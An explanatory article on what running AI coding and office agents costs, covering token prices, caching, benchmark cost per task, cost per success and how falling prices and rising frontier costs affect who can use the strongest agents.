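# How the cost of running AI agents limits who can use the strongest ones

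## What does running an AI agent cost, and what counts as access to one?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to work on a task someone gives it, such as fixing a bug in a program. It might open files, run commands or search the web, then read the results and continue until the task ends. Well-known examples are the coding agents GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

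Every agent involves two kinds of cost, training and inference. Training produces the model before anyone uses it, and Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Inequality* that only a few major technology firms can afford it. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Each use costs far less than training, but the cost recurs every time, and Sharp and colleagues add that inference can become expensive as tasks get more complex. Customers' bills depend on inference, so customers pay more as they use more.

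### Tokens, prices and effort

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters or three quarters of an English word long. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives this estimate on its *Pricing* page. It also estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

Input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, have separate prices. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as its most capable generally available model. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Having it read that research paper once costs a dollar. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output costs more because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

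Per-token prices are a slightly unreliable measure of cost. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, and the new one may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A customer can therefore pay a third more for the same text at an unchanged list price.

The customer can also partly control how much the model writes through the reasoning effort setting, which has five levels on Claude models, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes the setting as a signal, not a strict budget, that affects all of the model's output, including its thinking and its requests to tools. In a coding agent, it also changes how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The effect on cost can be large.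 Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 11.5% on a set of 50 hard coding tasks at low effort, for $5.35 a task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00 a task. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises against max for ordinary work because it often gives only a small gain over the level below.

### The agent loop

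The surrounding program, which developers call the scaffold or harness, runs the loop like this:

1. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes a short output that asks for a tool, for example to open a file.
3. The program runs the tool and adds both the model's output and the tool's result to the end of the prompt.
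4. The program sends the whole, now longer, prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

The fourth step costs the most because the model keeps no memory between calls. The program has to send the entire history every time, including files the model read forty steps earlier.

Real traffic therefore contains far more input than output. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, sampled over one week in June 2026. The median call had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 tokens of output, excluding reasoning tokens. On average, 48% of the input was conversation history and another 28% came from tool calls. Users started only 13% of the calls, and the agent's loop generated the rest.

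The growth follows a simple formula. If every step adds *c* tokens, then step *k* reads *k* × *c* tokens, and a task of *n* steps reads

*c* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. That is roughly proportional to the square of the number of steps, so a task with twice as many steps needs nearly four times the input.

### A worked bill

A hypothetical task of 50 steps would cost $42.80 at Fable 5.2's prices. The first prompt contains 4,000 tokens of instructions and the user's request. Each later step adds another 4,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 1,000 and a tool returned about 3,000. The model reads the whole prompt again on every call, so it reads 4,000 tokens on the first call, 8,000 on the second and 200,000 on the fiftieth. This adds up to 5.1 million input tokens, most of them repeated from earlier calls. The input costs $40.80, and the 50,000 tokens of output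 cost $2.00.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt into an internal working state, which Martin calls the expensive part of handling input. The provider can store that state. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored state and processes only what is new. Reading cached text on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Storing text costs more than normal input, however. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists $10 per million tokens for five minutes of storage and $16 for an hour.

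In the 50-step task each of the 200,000 tokens enters the cache once, for $2.00. The calls re-read 4.9 million cached tokens, for $0.98. Output still costs $2.00. The total is $4.98, or $6.18 with the one-hour cache. (Charging new text at the plain $8 gives about $4.60, which misses the surcharge for storage.)

With caching, the computing work grows roughly linearly as a task gets longer, but the bill still grows quadratically because every cached read is charged, though at a much lower rate. Engineers sometimes say that caching turns quadratic growth into linear growth. InfoQ (2026) uses those terms in reporting OpenAI's account of Codex, which comes from the company blog post *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The figures below show the cost of the same task at greater lengths with the five-minute cache.

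| Steps | Input tokens read | Bill without caching | Bill with caching | Share of cached bill spent on re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1 million | $42.80 | $4.98 | 20% |
| 100 | 20.2 million | $165.60 | $11.96 | 33% |
| 200 | 80.4 million | $651.20 | $31.92 | 50% |

A session's history cannot keep growing, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a session nears that limit, the agent "compacts" the history by having the model write a summary, and the loop continues from there. Liu and colleagues found that a typical compaction cut the prompt by 73%, which also made most of the cached state useless. Only 7.8% of Copilot sessions were compacted, but they accounted for 44% of all tokens.

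The price of cached reads can matter as much as input and output prices. The same 50-step run would cost $9.90 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, twice the Fable bill. Astra's input and output prices are only a quarter higher than Fable's, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists cached input at $1.00 per million tokens, five times Fable's price. Claude Opus 5.5 charges half of Fable's input and output prices and the same for cached reads, so its bill is $2.98. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model for high-volume work, comes to about 35 cents. These comparisons hold the number of steps fixed, but real models differ a good deal in how many they take, so a model with a lower price per token can end up with the larger bill. On one set of coding problems, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

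Caching also fails fairly easily. By default, Anthropic's cached copy expires five minutes after its last use. If a slow test run holds up the agent for ten minutes just before step 50, the program must store all 200,000 tokens again, and the input for that call costs $2.00 instead of 8 cents. In the Copilot data, about 90% of input came from the cache while an agent was working through a request. On the first call after the user came back with a new request, this share fell to 55%, and when the session had moved to a different model, it fell to 8%.

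On top of token prices, Anthropic charges smaller fees of $10 per thousand web searches and, for agents that run on its servers, $0.08 per hour of running time. It halves token prices for work that customers submit in batches and can wait for, but this discount doesn't apply to agents on its servers.

Users can't know in advance what an agent run will cost. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems and found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. When asked to predict their own token use, every model underestimated it, and the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Users pay for tokens whether or not the attempt succeeds, so each run is a risk for a person on a small budget, while a large company can average that risk out over thousands of runs.

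### How much more than chat?

The figure that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat comes from the same paper by Bai and colleagues. Trade publications often repeat it and credit Microsoft Research, which lists Bai and colleagues on its website, but most of them work at universities. In the paper, coding agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. These ratios compare a whole agent task with one whole conversation. The models date from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest.

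Production data suggest a smaller but still large gap. Liu and colleagues compare their median of 68,000 input tokens per call with about 750 in earlier studies of text chat, a ratio of roughly 90. An agent also makes several calls for each request. Within Copilot, people who only asked questions used 23,000 tokens per request, while the heaviest group of agent users used 1.1 million, about 50 times as many. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as an ordinary chat.

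The difference shrinks further when measured in money. Cached reads make up 95% of the tokens in the 50-step Fable task but only a fifth of its cost. Bai and colleagues found that cached reads were also the largest item in dollars, but they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a cached read costs a tenth of the input price rather than a fortieth.

### What counts as access

At $5 a task, many people could afford to try one of the strongest agents, but far fewer could afford to run it all day or to run a thousand at once. Sharp and colleagues, who study the inequality that agents may create, divide access into availability, quality and quantity, and cost affects all three.

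Availability is whether a person or organisation can use even a single agent. Sharp and colleagues separate formal access (someone offers the agent, the law permits it, the infrastructure exists) from the practical ability to use it, which depends on price, language and digital skills. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an example of missing formal access. Google announced the model on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that it was still in limited release on 9 November.

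An agent's quality covers how intelligent its underlying model is, how fast and reliable the agent is, which tools it can use and how it tends to behave. Quality can differ even between two customers using the same model. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the token price, and a customer who can only afford low effort gets less thorough work than one who can afford high effort.

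Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. Anthropic says that in its testing, Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that a lead agent assigns to parts of a job. If a thousand subagents each did the 50-step task, the total cost would be about $5,000. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that the returns from adding agents can diminish steeply when the agents are very similar.

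People go without the strongest agents for several reasons, only some of which involve money. Sharp and colleagues point out that some people choose not to use agents.

A customer is priced out when the provider is willing to sell but the customer cannot pay. A volunteer who maintains open-source software would need about $2,500 to run the 50-step task on each of 500 bug reports.

A rate limit caps use over a given period, even for people who are willing to pay. Anthropic sorts its developer customers into tiers with rising limits, and those who need more than the top tier allows must negotiate with its sales team. A limit can also reduce quality in a way that is easy to miss. In the Copilot data, about 6% of sessions changed model partway, mostly after errors or because of rate limits. When users let the software choose the model, 52% of the changes were to a weaker one.

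Users who are refused approval for a model cannot gain access by paying more. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and token price as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic reserves it for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable's safeguards pass many questions on those subjects to less capable models. A security researcher without approval may therefore pay for Fable and still have a weaker model answer the questions most relevant to their work.

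Lack of skill is the hardest barrier to see from outside, partly because it raises the bill. Martin describes an automated search that changed a customer-support agent's model, effort level and instructions to find a better set-up. The cost fell to about a fifth, while the score on 14 unseen support tickets rose from 78.6% to 90.5%. The test was tiny and run by the company selling the product, but a poor set-up can raise the cost. For example, if a developer puts the current time at the top of each prompt, the opening words change at every call. The stored copy then never matches, and the developer pays to store the full text again each time. This raises the cost of the 50-step task from $4.98 to $53.

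## What does a task cost with today's strongest agents?

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs an average of $26.54 per task on the main test run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. That is about five times as much as the hypothetical 50-step task with caching. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* also reports an average time of 44 minutes per task. Fable 5.2 scores highest on the test and is the most expensive and second slowest of 73 models.

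The test is the Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the score. One coding benchmark has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and the agent gets credit only if a maintainer would accept its change. One science benchmark has 70 research tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal.

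The firm calculates cost per task by dividing each benchmark's total token bill (fresh input, cache storage, cached reads, reasoning and answers) by its number of tasks. It then averages the nine results, using the same weights as the score. This average mixes long agent runs with short questions, because two benchmarks with a quarter of the weight consist mostly of factual or exam questions. If those questions cost almost nothing, tasks in the other seven benchmarks average about $35 with Fable 5.2.

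The calculation covers only tokens, not search fees, the machines agents run code on, or the time of whoever checks the work. The 44-minute figure is also incomplete, because the firm divides the number of tokens a model writes by its writing speed and doesn't count the time tools take to run.

The figures for the three Meta models in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page. GPT-6 Astra is the September predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The values in the last column are calculated by division and rounded.

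| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Tasks for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | 160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | 790 |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 | 140 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 37 | $2.39 | 420 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 | 7,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | 1,000 |

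One Fable task costs as much as 190 Muse Ember tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 19 index points higher than Ember and costs $1.13 more per task, while Fable scores ten points higher than Sol and costs $25.27 more. Index points aren't equal units of usefulness, however, and those last ten may matter a great deal for hard work.

Models that cost more don't always score higher. Muse Wonder costs more than GPT-6 Astra and scores 13 points lower. Among the ten highest-scoring models in October, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with a score of 50, so its cost should fall in that range. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46 in October, the highest of any open-weight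 model (one whose parameters anyone can download), although its developer had not yet released the weights. It led all the models tested on one of the coding benchmarks.

Nearly all of these figures are for maximum effort, which Anthropic advises against for ordinary work. Lowering the effort changes the cost as much as switching models does. Opus 5.5 costs a tenth as much at low effort as at max, but its score falls from 58 to 35, below that of Muse Ember, which is far cheaper than Opus 5.5 even at low effort. Dropping just one level can be a much better tradeoff. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and took 19 minutes per task at max, while at xhigh, one level down, it scored 55 and took 9 minutes. Artificial Analysis puts Astra's cost at low effort at $1.42.

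The figures also depend heavily on which tasks Artificial Analysis chooses. At the start of September, it put Fable 5.1 at about $3.76 per task at max effort, on the version of the index it was using then. On version 5, the same model cost $13.04 per task. Cost per task is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test at the same time, but much less useful for predicting what anyone's own work will cost.

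### The cost of office work

AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, is closer to a job that a company might assign. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four projects, each of which imitates several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The agent might have to produce a financial model or a board presentation. The facts it needs are spread over hundreds of files, including emails, chat messages and data exports, and some of them contradict each other. The firm checks each result against a list of requirements and compares its analysis and presentation with those of other models. It combines the three results into an Elo rating, a type of score used to rank chess players.

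When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led it at an average of more than $31 per task. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 4 cents per task, roughly 800 times less, but none of the cheapest models came near the top. In the middle of the range, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 rated about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much. On the usual chess rating scale, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of the time.

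Neither the number of tokens a model generates nor the time it takes is a good guide to the quality of the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated slightly more tokens per task than Fable 5 (146,000 against 139,000) but was rated about 720 points lower. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes per task on its xhigh setting, about half as long as Opus 4.8, and still ranked in the top five.

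By July the best result was cheaper, with Claude Opus 5 taking the lead at $17.79 per task at max effort. Artificial Analysis described its lower settings as Fable-level work at half the cost. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Opus 5 at high effort cost $10.41 and rated higher than Fable 5, which cost $22.30. That figure for Fable 5 was more than a quarter lower than in June, so it's risky to compare costs from different months even for one model.

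Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the overall index but no longer leads on office work. On the December leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1811 points, Opus 5.5 is second with 1796 and Fable 5.2 is third with 1781. The gap between Sonnet and Fable is larger than the margins of error.

### Why token prices mislead

Fable 5.2's input and output prices are a fifth lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but Fable costs more than four times as much per index task. Astra cost more in the 50-step example because both models were given the same number of steps and tokens. On the index, those numbers depend on how each model works. Over the whole test, Fable read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, while Astra read 1.68 billion and wrote 54 million. At list prices, the output alone comes to $11,000 for Fable and about $2,700 for Astra. The contrast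 is even clearer with Opus 5.5, whose input and output prices are 60% lower than Astra's but whose cost per task is 61% higher.

A model with a lower list price often costs more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which think in text before they answer, on twelve sets of tasks in mathematics, science, programming and agent work. Across 336 comparisons of two models on the same set of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more 32% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

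In one example from the first version of the paper, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a problem about the odds of winning a lottery, with final answers of about the same length. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 tokens of thinking first, and Gemini wrote 11,749. Providers bill thinking as output, even when the customer can't see it. GPT-5.2's 1,023 output tokens cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million, and Gemini's 12,335 cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

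To check whether thinking was the cause, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if thinking tokens were free. The number of reversals fell by 70%. The first version of their paper covered nine sets of tasks and no agents. In the revised version, they added agents and found that the number of turns was a second cause. On the same request, one model may take ten times as many turns as another.

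How much each cause matters depends on the task. *The Reasoning Tax*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, reports that thinking accounts for a median of 94.7% of output cost when models answer single questions. For agent tasks, Bai and colleagues found that input cost more than output, so the number of turns and the length of each prompt matter more.

In the most extreme price reversal in Chen and colleagues' paper, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a multiple-choice exam, even though Haiku had the higher list price. But Haiku seems to have run without extended thinking, so the gap partly reflects a difference in how the models were used. GPT-5.2, which did use extended thinking, cost about a sixth as much as Gemini on the same exam and is probably the fairer example of a reversal.

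*The Price of Thinking* (2026) raises the related objection that the study ran each model at only one reasoning effort setting. A different setting could remove some reversals and create others. The paper also found that leaving the setting out of a request affects models differently, even models from the same company. Customers who don't specify it may therefore be buying quite different amounts of reasoning without knowing it.

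Newer models show the same pattern at settings people can choose. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the model, from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet line, would cost more per task than Opus 4.8 once a promotional price ended, and it scored slightly lower. It used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. By contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the token prices of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that it used fewer tokens than any other agent on the firm's coding index, where it matched Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost.

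Anthropic cut the price of cached reads for Fable 5.1 from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. On the index of the time, this saved about $1.40, or 27%, on a task that would otherwise have cost $5.16. A customer who looked only at the input and output prices would have missed this saving.

### How much the bill varies between runs

The cost of running the same model on the same task varies from run to run. Bai and colleagues ran each software problem four times, and on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. For single questions, Chen and colleagues found that the amount of thinking varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when they sent the same question to the same model again.

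Spending more mostly didn't improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. Of the 500 problems, all eight models failed on 100 and all eight succeeded on 230. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on a typical problem that every model failed than on one that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. The models apparently had no reliable way to detect that they were stuck.

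An experienced programmer's judgment of how hard a problem looks doesn't help much in predicting what a run will cost. Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes than on the average problem they expected to take over an hour. A person with money for only a few runs should probably budget for twice the average cost and set a spending limit, since a run that has become unusually expensive is no more likely to succeed.

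### Cost per success

A failed attempt costs money too, so a cheap agent that often fails can be a bad buy. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a simple measure for this, the expected spending for one correct answer. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, then

cost per success = *C* / *R*

The formula gives the expected cost for someone who retries until the agent succeeds. They always pay *C* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *R* it fails, and they face the same expected cost again. If *v* is the cost per success, then *v* = *C* + (1 − *R*)*v*, which gives *v* = *C* / *R*. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success.

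The developers of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, gave GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, three attempts at each of 21 programming tasks (Ruby on Rails, 2026). It passed 52 of the 63 attempts (83%) for $3.31 in total, or 5.3 cents per attempt and 6.4 cents per success. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at 15 times the cost, or about 95 cents per success.

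Ranking by cost per success can reverse a ranking by score. In Martin's coding test, Claude Fable 5 cost $46.50 per success at low effort and $61.50 at max, so low effort looks like the better buy even though it solved far fewer tasks.

That conclusion is premature, because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and solves half of a set of problems. The formula gives $2 per success. But if the agent always solves the easy half and never solves the hard half, an easy problem costs $1 and a hard one can't be solved at any price. Low effort may be cheaper for Fable 5 only because it solves the easy tasks, so a person who needs one particular hard task done could keep retrying at low effort and never succeed.

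Erol and colleagues deal with this by calculating the cost of each problem separately and assuming that a human expert can step in wherever the model would cost more. Calculated this way, a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, cost an average of $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.85 with OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models such as o1 tended to have higher token prices, but o1 left far less for the expert to do. Both models are now very old, but the result still explains why someone might rationally pay for the strongest agent, since the cheaper one fails on exactly the problems that are expensive to solve any other way.

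The formula also works poorly when a result can be partly right. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks, and dividing $31 by 3% gives over $1,000 per fully correct result. In practice, almost all users would take a mostly correct draft and fix it themselves or have someone else do so, at a cost that depends on who does the work and how long it takes.

Checking the results is probably the largest cost these figures leave out. Retrying until an attempt succeeds requires a way to tell whether it has. The Rails tests do this automatically, but a person may have to read every attempt at a legal memo or a security report. If each check costs *h*, the cost per success becomes (*C* + *h*) / *R*.

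Suppose a weak agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong one costs $25 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking each attempt is free, the weak agent costs $10 per success and the strong one about $28. If each check costs $20, both cost $50 per success. If checks cost more than that, the strong agent is cheaper.

Having a skilled person check an agent's work can easily cost more than $20, and checking isn't the only demand on their time. In the essay *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI tried to get agents to do three tasks that people there had already done. This took 30 to 60 minutes of effort per task, and the researcher thought that more work on the set-up could have improved the results. Teams with good automatic tests avoid much of this cost, so they can use cheap agents that would end up costing more for a team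 that has to read everything.

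## Why do prices fall while the best agents stay expensive?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 every year, but the best model on the market tends to cost more to run than the best one before it. People often confuse these two trends. The first is in the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which someone can buy a set level of performance on a given date, such as a score of 75% on a particular exam. The second is in the frontier cost, which is the cost of running the best-performing model on that date. Falling prices therefore help people who would be content with last year's best agent more than those who need this month's best.

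### How quickly a given level gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, which amounts to a 13-fold fall in a year (0.53⁴, or about 8% of the original price).

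Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. At the end of January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold. That is unusually steep, since at the average rate the price would fall only about 47-fold in 18 months.

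The rate at which prices fall varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It depends even more on how recently AI first reached a given level of performance. The price of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology push the price down. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

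Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got a somewhat lower figure, 5- to 10-fold a year, by a different method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to them:

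log(price) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The yearly change in log price between models with the same score is *c*. On GPQA Diamond, *c* was −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, every year. The price fell by a factor of 11.7 a year on mock papers for the AIME mathematics competition, and by a factor of 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software projects.

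Both of these estimates are far below some older ones. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. That study tracked the price per token, which Gundlach and colleagues point out leaves out the increase in tokens used by newer reasoning models. It also included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

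Gundlach and colleagues also tried to work out where the savings come from. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Prices for all models fell by a factor of 5.3 per year, which is 1.15 times the open-weight figure, and they attribute the difference to competition squeezing profit margins. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for competition on the AIME problems, so this part of the estimate is quite unstable. Competition matters for access because a company with no close rival has less reason to pass its savings on.

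Some of the fall in prices could also come from companies selling at a loss. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expected the curve to be much flatter if it included the losses that investors have covered.

### Why the best model gets more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Their explanation is that the amount of inference needed to set a new record grows faster than the price of inference falls. Suppose the price falls to a tenth, but improving the score by one more percentage point takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs 100 / 10 = 10 times as much as the old one did when it was set, even though matching the old score now costs a tenth of what it did.

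More inference helps because of how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that this training makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs, including longer reasoning and more tool calls. If a model can use ten times as many tokens productively, its owner has a reason to pay for them. The commentary also argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of any particular capability falls quickly once a model first reaches it.

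Higher spending accounts for much of the measured progress on some tests. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the software and mathematics benchmarks. These are correlations, though, and a newer model could be both more expensive and better for other reasons.

They also conclude that many consumers can use the best models today, but that if frontier costs keep rising, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to use them.

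The evidence for the rise is thin, because there were only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. With so few points, one unusually expensive model can change the slope a lot, which is probably part of the reason the estimates range from 3 to 18. Frontier cost also depends heavily on how much someone is willing to spend. For the most expensive result of the period, OpenAI paid about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and few customers would have paid that much.

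### The frontier in 2026

The data of Gundlach and colleagues end in November 2025, so Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is the best source for what has happened since. But the firm keeps changing the tests in its index, which changes the cost of a "task". In October 2026, version 5 added two benchmarks of long agent tasks and dropped three others. The table below shows how the measured cost of four models, all run at max effort, changed when the index did.

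| Model | Cost per task on an older version | Cost per task on a newer version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 (July) | $1.99 (late September) | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.72 (late September) | $1.27 (October) | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 (late September) | $6.24 (October) | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 (1 September) | $13.04 (October) | 3.5 |

The July figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the late September ones from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). When both models were tested on the September version, GPT-6.1 Sol cost 64% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's cost in July with GPT-6.1 Sol's in October would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's mid-priced model had become 22% more expensive. Scores can't be compared across versions either. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 66 on 1 September and 53 about a week later.

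The best Claude models still get more expensive when compared within one version. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), which reproduces a post by Artificial Analysis, reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached reads by 75%. Without that cut, the increase would have been around 65%.

Anthropic cut the price of input and output tokens by 20% for Fable 5.2, and Franzen's price table shows the same cut for storing and re-reading cached text. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a cost of $26.54 per task, about twice the $13.04 that Fable 5.1 cost two weeks earlier on nearly the same version of the index. Since token prices fell, the doubled cost per task means that Fable 5.2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens, if the mix of token types stayed the same.

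Together, the two increases amount to a rise of about 2.4-fold from Fable 5, available by June, to Fable 5.2 in November. That pace is within the 3- to 18-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier models. But the rise covers only two steps in one company's product line, and the Fable models were not alone at the top for the whole period. Frontier cost moved in jumps, some of them downward. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost. By late October Opus 5.5 led at $10.04 per task, and two weeks later Fable 5.2 took the lead at $26.54.

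These figures are also for max effort, which is not always worth the price. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at max, according to Franzen, and scored lower than it did one effort level down. At high effort it cost $6.72 and nearly equalled the score of Opus 5.5 at max, which cost $12.82. In late October, Opus 5.5 had the best FrontierCode score Artificial Analysis had measured. The release of Fable 5.2 therefore roughly halved the cost of coding at close to the earlier leader's level, while more than doubling the cost of using the top model on the overall index.

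Cheaper models have been catching up very quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and matched Astra's score of 57 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol costs about 94 cents per task, roughly 15% of Astra's $6.24. Most of the saving comes from Sol's token prices, which are a fifth of Astra's.

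### How long a smaller budget has to wait

If prices at a fixed level keep falling, a buyer who can't afford the best agent today can afford an equally good one later. A simple formula gives the waiting time. Let *P* be today's price, *B* the buyer's budget per task and *f* the factor by which the price falls each year. After *t* years the price is *P* / *f*^*t*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives

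*t* = ln(*P* / *B*) / ln(*f*)

Fable 5.2 at max effort costs 26.54 times what a buyer with $1 per task can spend. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that buyer will have to wait about 15 months to afford it (ln 26.54 / ln 13 = 3.28 / 2.56 = 1.28 years). If they fall 5-fold a year, the wait is about two years (3.28 / 1.61 = 2.04 years).

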